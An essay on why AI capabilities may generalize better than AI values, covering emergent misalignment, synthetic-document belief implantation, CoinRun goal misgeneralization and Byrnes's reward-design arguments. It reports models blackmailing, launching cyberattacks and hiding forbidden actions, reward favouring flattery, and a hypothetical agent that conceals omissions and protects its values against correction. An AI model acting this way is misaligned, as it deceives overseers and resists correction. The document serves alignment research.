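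In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a study from OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues produced the effect by training a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's score fell by 0.35 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment unrelated to medicine.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen, though a language model doesn't literally choose by adding two numbers. Suppose one feature is "this would harm the user" and another is "this would harm the user in a medical matter", and an answer's value is the sum of the weights of the features it has. The weights start at (−2, 0), so every harmful answer has a value of −2 and the model avoids it. A trainer then raises the value of harmful medical answers, which have both features, to +2. The standard rule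 divides the correction of 4 equally between the two features, so the weights become (0, 2). A harmful answer about tax has only the first feature, so its value rises from −2 to 0. The model no longer avoids such answers, even though the trainer only trained it on medical ones.

The spread is good evidence for Millidge's picture of shared concepts. If the network had represented medical harm and financial harm quite separately, training on one should not have affected the other. A shared concept of harm makes good values easier to spread but also easier to overturn, because sharing let a small amount of bad training change the model's behavior almost everywhere. In the example, φ stays the same throughout, so the model would still recognize harm as well as before but would stop avoiding it.

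Jagadeesh and colleagues mainly tested whether good conduct spreads too. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in areas such as health, law and engineering, and based the reward for these on 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 other tests, this model did better than one that had the same amount of ordinary training. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The model was better by a statistically clear margin on 30 tests and clearly worse on three.

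In a stricter experiment, all of the special conversations were about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from a very poor 0.14 to 0.40.

In a further control, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the special conversations from the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness in them instead of the 15 traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the original reward had improved seven of them. Both models were trained on the same questions about medicine, law and engineering, so the difference came from what was rewarded and is unlikely to reflect a difference in factual knowledge. The opposing view is therefore right that good conduct depends on how training connects concepts to behaviour, but the right reward in one area produced a connection that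 extended well beyond it.

Even so, a model that behaves well in one way may behave badly in another. For example, an unusually honest model may still be unusually willing to cheat at coding. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11. One common factor explained 28 per cent of the variation, compared with the roughly 15 to 21 per cent expected by chance.

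The good training also seemed to keep later damage from spreading. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the improved model to give bad medical advice, its HealthBench score fell by 0.31, nearly as much as before, but its general misalignment score fell by only 0.08. But the comparison model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, so a long course of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

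### Cakes baked at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic documents to implant false facts, which allows a comparison with values. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. They tested 24 facts, training a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for each one on 40,000 documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

They tested whether the model used an implanted fact when nobody mentioned it by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. Its answers generally fitted the implanted facts, even when the connection took several steps of reasoning. The model also kept most of these beliefs after a warning that it had just been trained on something false, and after four rounds of argument with another AI. In a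 separate experiment with the reasoning model Qwen 3-32B, thinking for longer did not remove the implanted beliefs either.

Telling a model a false fact in its instructions was much less effective. The model would use the fact but often gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a compromise in which a model is trained to accept any fact in a marked part of its instructions. This worked better than plain instructions, but under repeated challenge the model still gave up these beliefs more easily than those implanted by documents.

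Implanted facts were weakest when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but marked it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Its belief therefore depended on the task, much as Claude's values depended on the name in the story.

These results complicate the feedback argument, which holds that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad values. The Llama model got no feedback from real baking. Its fragile false beliefs were fragile because they conflicted with other things it knew, and a plausible falsehood had little to conflict with. While a model is frozen and only produces text, its mistake about cakes may last as long as a flaw in its values. An agent that ran a real oven would at least see the burnt cakes, though it would need some way to remember them.

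Documents seem to implant facts more deeply than values. The false temperature affected oven code and bakery budgets, while OpenAI's stories of well-behaved AIs made no overall difference when the model worked as an agent. Anthropic's documents did affect conduct in tests far removed from the documents' content, but the model still blackmailed people in 19 per cent of cases. However, OpenAI put its models through lengthy reinforcement learning after the documents, and Slocum and colleagues did not. The tests also differed in that a model gives up nothing by using a wrong temperature, whereas refusing to cheat on an impossible problem means failing it.

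Even if the training were matched, learning values from text would differ from learning facts in another way. A document can state that cakes bake at 450 degrees, but it can only describe what someone values. To act on a document about Claude's honesty, the model has to learn that Claude is honest and also behave as Claude. The model's different answers about what Claude thinks and what "you" think suggest that it can learn the fact without fully behaving as Claude. This is the closest thing in a language model to Byrnes's problem of grounding.

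### A fairer comparison

These experiments come closer than any experiments on people to comparing facts and values in one learner, because researchers can copy a network and control exactly what each copy learns next. A fair test would implant a new fact and a new value in copies of the same network, using the same number of documents and the same later training. The value should be arbitrary, because every language model has already learned a lot about common values such as honesty during pretraining.

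For example, the fact might be that contracts signed on a Friday take effect a week late in some invented country. The value might be an objection to signing contracts there on Fridays, with no practical reason behind it. Researchers could then give both copies the same tasks, equally far from their training documents, such as drafting a purchasing calendar, planning a wedding or acting as an agent with a deadline.

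They should also ask the second copy what a person with this objection would do, to check that it still understands the value when it fails to act on it. Then they could train both copies further on mathematics and repeat the tests. The opposing view would gain strong support if the late contracts still affected the calendars after the objection no longer did, while the second copy could still explain the objection perfectly. If both effects faded together, Millidge's view would look more plausible. They would need to repeat this with many facts and values, since the fact and the value in any one pair might not be equally easy to learn.

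Ideally, the models would not know that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports the surprising result that models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Those that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a comparison between two copies might be reliable even if the exact rate of good conduct in each was not.

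### Simplicity and good aims

Training tends to find fairly simple solutions, which helps explain why a model that does well on its training tasks usually does well on others. According to a 2026 argument, this tendency helps competence generalize much more than it helps good conduct generalize, though many people expect it to help with both.

The world is regular enough that a simple program for predicting it will contain a fairly accurate description of it. But the simplest program that earns the most reward from human graders will not necessarily share the graders' values. Suppose the graders give an honest answer 1 point, but give a flattering answer 1.1 points when the user is wrong, which happens in one conversation in ten. A model that is always honest averages 1 point. A model that flatters users when they are wrong and is otherwise honest averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 1.01 points.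 Training favours the second model, and more data of the same kind would favour it more reliably.

Training can make a language model more capable even when the data or the reward is wrong, because almost any task rewards intelligence. An engineer who means to train a model on weather records but accidentally loads Spanish Wikipedia will still get a more knowledgeable model. Learning to fool the graders also takes some intelligence. But training favours wanting what the designers want only if the reward is accurate.

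The best reply is that training starts from a network that already has a concept of honesty, rather than choosing among all possible programs. Giving that concept more weight everywhere may be a simpler change than learning a separate rule for each kind of conversation. The health experiment supports this, since rewarding good conduct in one area improved conduct in others. So does emergent misalignment, in which models apparently became worse in general more easily than they became worse only in code or medicine.

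But the network also has a concept of flattery, and giving that more weight is just as simple. Simplicity can favour broad aims over narrow ones, but the reward has to favour good aims over bad ones, and it can fail to do so in unfamiliar settings. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's own reward model to select transcripts of good behaviour for training, the results were worse than when they used a language model that only checked whether the assistant had misbehaved in the way the scenario tempted it to. The reward model measured good conduct poorly in those scenarios, which counts against Millidge's optimism about reward models. Good aims therefore probably do need more careful training than competence does, as the argument from simplicity implies. The argument is less convincing as a reason to expect bad aims, because Jagadeesh and colleagues got good conduct to spread widely with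 rewards that were surely imperfect.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) is more pessimistic. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies how networks work internally, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which the obvious method generalized poorly and a few carefully prepared ones did much better. Lindsey had some reason to stress the problem, because he was explaining why his team had changed its priorities, but Anthropic has little to gain by exaggerating its own models' faults.

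He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Breaking into a stranger's computer requires knowledge that works outside training, so in those attacks the models' skill carried over to the real world better than their restraint. But the two are hard to separate completely, because a model that mistakes a real computer for part of an exercise is also wrong about a fact.

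## AI agents that keep learning from a reward function

A frozen language model keeps whatever values it learned in training. By contrast, the AI design closest to the brain has a world model, a value function that guides its choices, and a reward function that keeps correcting the value function for as long as the agent runs. Byrnes thinks nobody has yet invented a version that learns as flexibly as a person. But researchers have trained simpler agents by reward for years, and one of them became the standard example of an agent whose skill generalized but whose goal did not.

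### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play the video game CoinRun from the pixels on the screen. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't just memorize a series of moves, but during training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

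The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what its reward was for.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from dodging monsters. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in plain view behind it.

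When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went to it much more reliably, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But in a similar experiment with cheese in the corner of a maze, Langosco and colleagues had to make the area where the cheese could appear much larger before the agent stopped relying on its location.

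The agent's network had one part that chose moves and another that estimated value. Langosco and colleagues showed the value-estimating part 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The estimated value was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent's moves did not follow its own value estimates, which in turn did not match the reward.

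### Did the agent know about the coin?

Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent lacked knowledge of the coin as well as a value for it. In terms of w · φ(x), the coin would be missing from φ, so training had no coin feature to weight. The agent learned its concepts from reward, and during training it could earn every reward without noticing the coin. Millidge expects capable agents to have a large world model trained by prediction, which would have to represent the coin because the coin is on the screen.

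Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is harder for him to explain. An agent in a maze earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying. The agent could still find keys and open chests with them, but it overvalued keys. However, it was a small network and may never have learned that a spare key is worthless.

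Later researchers have tried several fixes. Trinh and Nguyen let the CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved its results. But when the agent's internal state determined when it asked, it asked only after things had gone wrong. An agent that doesn't represent the coin has no basis for treating a misplaced coin as unusual.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and produced two hypotheses, that its earlier rewards had been for reaching the coin or for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then look at a picture illustrating each hypothesis and pick the coin. After more training based on that choice, the agent got the coin 71.7 per cent of the time. A version that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without human input, got it 65.42 per cent of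 the time. So the agent could identify the goals its designers might have intended, but it needed a person to choose between them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case regret instead of maximizing their average reward. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got. Suppose the coin is worth 10 and is away from the end of the level in one training level in 1,000, and an agent that always runs right gets it in every level but that one. Its average reward is 9.99 out of a possible 10, so training for a high average can barely improve it. Its regret in the odd level is 10, so training to reduce the worst regret will concentrate on that level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training for the highest average but not approximate training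 for the lowest worst-case regret. In simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal behaviour. The method still needs at least one level that separates the coin from the end, and outside a game someone has to think of that case.

All the standard agents had stopped learning from reward before the test. An agent that kept learning would probably have recovered without any of these repairs. It would have run into the coin in more than half the levels and received a reward of 10 each time, but no reward for reaching the wall.

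### Too much correction or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay from August 2025, Byrnes explains why he doubts that continued correction would keep every agent's values on course, even if it would have fixed the CoinRun agent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the range of abilities that people have. Such an agent must keep learning facts to be useful, but its designers could choose when to stop correcting its desires, and Byrnes expects problems whether or not they stop.

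Suppose the purchasing manager's firm has an agent that deals with suppliers and sends her a monthly report, and its reward is her rating of the report. Each report has two relevant features, scored 1 for yes and −1 for no: whether every sentence is true, and whether she ends up with a true picture. In training, honest reports scored (1, 1) and earned a rating of 2. The agent's weights are (1, 1), so it values an honest report at 2 and a report that scores (−1, −1) at −2.

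Suppose the firm keeps correcting the agent's desires. One month the agent overlooks a coming shortage and tells her that supplies are secure. She is relieved, has no way to check, and gives the report a 3. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for reassuring reports, and each rating closes half the gap, the estimate rises from −2 to 0.5, then to 1.75 and 2.375. After three such reports, the agent prefers reassuring her to telling her the truth. By then its world model may be excellent, and it may know about the shortage. If the shortage arrives and she rates the report terribly, the agent will learn to avoid that omission, but it will keep making omissions she never discovers.

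Suppose the firm stops correcting the agent while it is still honest. A year later the agent devises a pricing scheme with thousands of linked forecasts. The scheme saves a lot of money, but no one can explain it both accurately and clearly. A full account would run to several thousand pages a month, and every sentence would be true, but it would mislead the manager, so it is at (1, −1) and scores 0. A simplified account would be strictly false but would leave her with the right idea, so it is at (−1, 1) and also scores 0. Training never settled whether literal truth or the manager's understanding matters more. If the weights had ended up at (1.1, 0.9) by chance, the full account would score 0.2 and the simplified one −0.2, so the agent would send her the full account.

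Byrnes calls this second problem concept extrapolation. As in model splintering, the associations that make up honesty usually occur together but no longer do in a strange case. The agent could ask the manager which report she would prefer, but if her answer changes its desires, the firm is correcting it again, with the same risk that she will prefer whatever reassures her.

Byrnes doubts that stopping the agent's learning at the right moment would solve the problem, as it does when statisticians stop training a model before it starts to fit the noise in its data. His reason is that this assumes the agent learns to be honest before it learns to exploit the ratings. He expects it to learn "don't get caught misleading her" before "don't mislead her", since her annoyance follows directly from catching the agent. This is plausible for an agent that learns from ratings alone, but less so for one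 that starts with a good concept of honesty from text, as language models do.

Byrnes also thinks people overestimate how well value concepts apply to new situations. Words such as "flourishing" and "helpful" partly mean "good". When the manager asks herself whether an unfamiliar way of life counts as flourishing, she imagines it and notices how she feels, so the concept seems to extend easily. An agent without her innate reactions would have only the word's associations to go on. One reader of the essay replied that Claude already reasons quite well about unusual moral cases, and that innate reactions are a poor guide, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting. Byrnes answered that he might have been thinking about this point wrongly. He had already argued that the odd cases people put to language models aren't truly new to them, because the internet contains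 so much science fiction and so many people's reactions to it.

### Writing a desire into the network

Engineers can look inside a network, while genes give no such access to a brain. In his 2023 *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes suggested that engineers could find the agent's concept of human flourishing and set its value very high by hand. They would then limit later corrections so that this desire could never fade and no other could rival it. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had proposed something similar in 2022.

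This would avoid having to teach the value through rewards, and it might also make one kind of cheating less likely. An agent that wanted people to flourish would have no reason to trick itself into believing that they were flourishing, because it would judge that plan by its present desires, and the plan wouldn't help anybody. One reader replied that people deceive themselves like this all the time.

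The engineers would first have to be sure they had found the right concept. The activity they labelled "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words, perhaps in a video. They could test it on many examples, but only from the familiar world, where flourishing and talk of it often occur together. Even the right concept would still have to extend to unfamiliar situations, which is why Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023. Some researchers hope to find a concept so precise that no discovery could make its meaning unclear, but he knows of none that would also be safe for a powerful agent to pursue and useful enough to matter.

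An agent might also stop the corrections itself. Byrnes imagines a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the campaign to succeed. An agent with plans for the future would have the same reason to protect its desires, and might do so by avoiding certain experiences or altering its own code. That would be welcome if its desires were good and disastrous otherwise. Which desires it protected could depend on the order in which it learned things, or on chance.

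### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

Most reward functions in AI depend only on what an agent does and what happens as a result. Byrnes argues that such functions can't distinguish lying from getting caught lying, because an undetected lie gets the same reward as the truth. He wants rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human compassion does.

He imagines a supernatural being who offers to vaporize a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. The aliens are so far away that nobody will ever find out. He refuses, saying that the thought of their suffering is itself a punishment, as immediate as stubbing his toe. An agent rewarded only for visible behaviour would feel no such punishment, so each time it broke a rule undetected, it would learn that breaking rules is to its advantage.

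Byrnes at first attributed much of human kindness to the way the brain stops updating compassion when nobody is present, as in his account of the hidden spider. In his 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he overstated this. Pausing the updates may explain phobias, but it doesn't make anyone kind. Kindness comes from a reward that depends on believing that the aliens are well.

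The reward function would need to locate that belief in the agent's network, which again raises the difficulty of finding the right concept. The belief also has to stay accurate. The agent could avoid the punishment by coming to think that the aliens don't suffer, and because it would never observe them, no failed prediction would correct it. Rewards that depend on an agent's beliefs also aren't always good. Curiosity depends on what an agent already knows or expects, and Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive would make an agent less safe.

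One reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested a different change, in which an agent treats reward as evidence of what is valuable rather than as the thing to maximize. The purchasing agent might then consider whether a rating of 3 meant that the report was good or only that the manager was relieved, and it would be cautious about taking irreversible actions based on her ratings. This would help with over-correction, but the agent would already need some idea of what the ratings were evidence of, which somebody would have to teach it.

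### Copying human social drives

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes reasons that some reward function can produce kind and honest people, because some people turn out that way. He would give an agent two human drives. Sympathy Reward would make the agent feel good when it thinks of people as happy and bad when it thinks of them as suffering. Approval Reward would make it feel good when it thinks people approve of it. He would leave out the versions of these drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

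Each drive has a serious weakness on its own. An agent with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. An agent with only a drive for approval could flatter people or brainwash them into adoring it. Byrnes hopes the approval drive will also grow into pride in being an agent that respects what people want, and that this pride will restrain the sympathy. He thinks some strength of sympathy between useless and overwhelming must exist, but he doesn't know what it is.

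Much depends on whether pride would survive a great difference in power. Byrnes considers himself unusually honest, and says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A very capable agent could be certain of not getting caught, so it might never picture this. But Byrnes says he also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and that he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that his real fear is failing to be an honest person. This is encouraging, but it is one man's introspection, and he has never had enough power to test it.

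An agent might also be wrong about whose welfare matters, ignoring people as most of us ignore bacteria, or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Or its plans for the future might gradually weaken its principles, for example if it shifted social norms until they permitted what it wanted.

His favourite design is an agent that loves working out what is true and telling people, even when they don't want to hear it. He hopes that an innate dislike of confusion could grow into pride in being honest and clear. He expects the plan to fail, and prefers it only because the others look worse. On the dilemma over correction, he now leans towards continuing to correct the agent's desires, since that is what happens to people, and trusting the agent to protect the values it cares about most.

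*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether the copying is necessary. It argues that an agent's motives can be quite alien, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the agent actually has a chance to go rogue. The agent's values would then need to generalize much less, because they wouldn't have to give good answers everywhere. But developers would still have to know roughly which chances to go rogue the agent will get, which is hard to predict for an agent that makes discoveries.

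### When the agent changes its own circumstances

CoinRun's designers chose when to move the coin, but an agent that comes up with new ideas can make that kind of change itself. Suppose the purchasing agent values keeping the firm's data secret and has learned that encrypted data is secret. If it then finds a way to break that encryption, the rule it learned no longer holds. Nobody could have tested the agent on this case, because the case didn't exist until the agent created it. Byrnes's demigod Ev had the same problem with people, who invented ice cream after she had chosen their drives.

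In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that public AI models could not yet make open-ended discoveries of this kind. Mathematical results from 2026 have made that judgment out of date, at least for the models the leading companies have built. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The same month, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of a method that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Byrnes's 2026 notes mention the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as something a future AGI might solve, and a proof made with AI appeared in November.

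The refutation also shows how many other results one discovery can affect. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that many results about the difficulty of other problems had depended on the hypothesis. Those results lost that support at once, and within days researchers had posted simpler versions of the proof.

These models did not yet work quite like the agent that worries Byrnes. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says that OpenAI's model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So people chose the problems. A language model's discoveries also normally change its network only if somebody later trains it on them. An agent that kept learning could build on each result and choose its own next problem. Mathematics is also an easy test of values, because a theorem about prime numbers rarely changes what is honest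 or kind. Discoveries in medicine, persuasion or finance would do so more often.

With a proof checker, an agent can go far beyond what people know in mathematics and still find out whether it is right, but it would have no similar way to check whether it had understood honesty correctly in a situation it had just invented. Keeping its inventions in the laboratory would only partly help, since Byrnes thinks that hard philosophical reflection could unsettle an agent's concepts even if the agent built nothing.

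### What the purchasing agent would do

The two views lead to different predictions about the purchasing agent, and its firm could test them. Over several years, the firm could record how accurate the agent's forecasts are, how well it predicts what the manager would call honest if she knew everything, and what it tells her. Auditors could secretly examine some of the reports she cannot check.

If Millidge is right, and the agent started with a rich world model and reasonable training, its honesty in reports should stay about as reliable as its judgments of what is honest. When it invents a new kind of contract, it should explain the contract the way it predicts she would want on reflection. If it discovers that reassuring reports earn higher ratings, it should tell her about this flaw in the ratings. Its conduct should improve as it learns more about people.

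Soares and Yudkowsky would expect the agent's forecasts to improve and its judgments of honesty to remain good while its reports increasingly depart from those judgments, especially in situations it has brought about. Byrnes's predictions depend on the reward. If the firm keeps correcting the agent using only her ratings, the ratings should rise while the results of the secret audits get worse, mainly because of omissions she can't detect. If the firm stops the corrections, copies that learned things in different orders should agree about ordinary invoices but disagree about new kinds of contract. An agent with social drives that work should stay honest even when it is sure nobody will check.

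If the agent's judgments of honesty got worse along with its reports, its understanding would have failed too, as the CoinRun agent's seems to have done, and the result would not show that a value had failed to generalize while knowledge did. Good reports would be informative only if the agent had real opportunities to mislead her and believed it could get away with it, since an agent that was honest only because it expected an audit would pass every other test.
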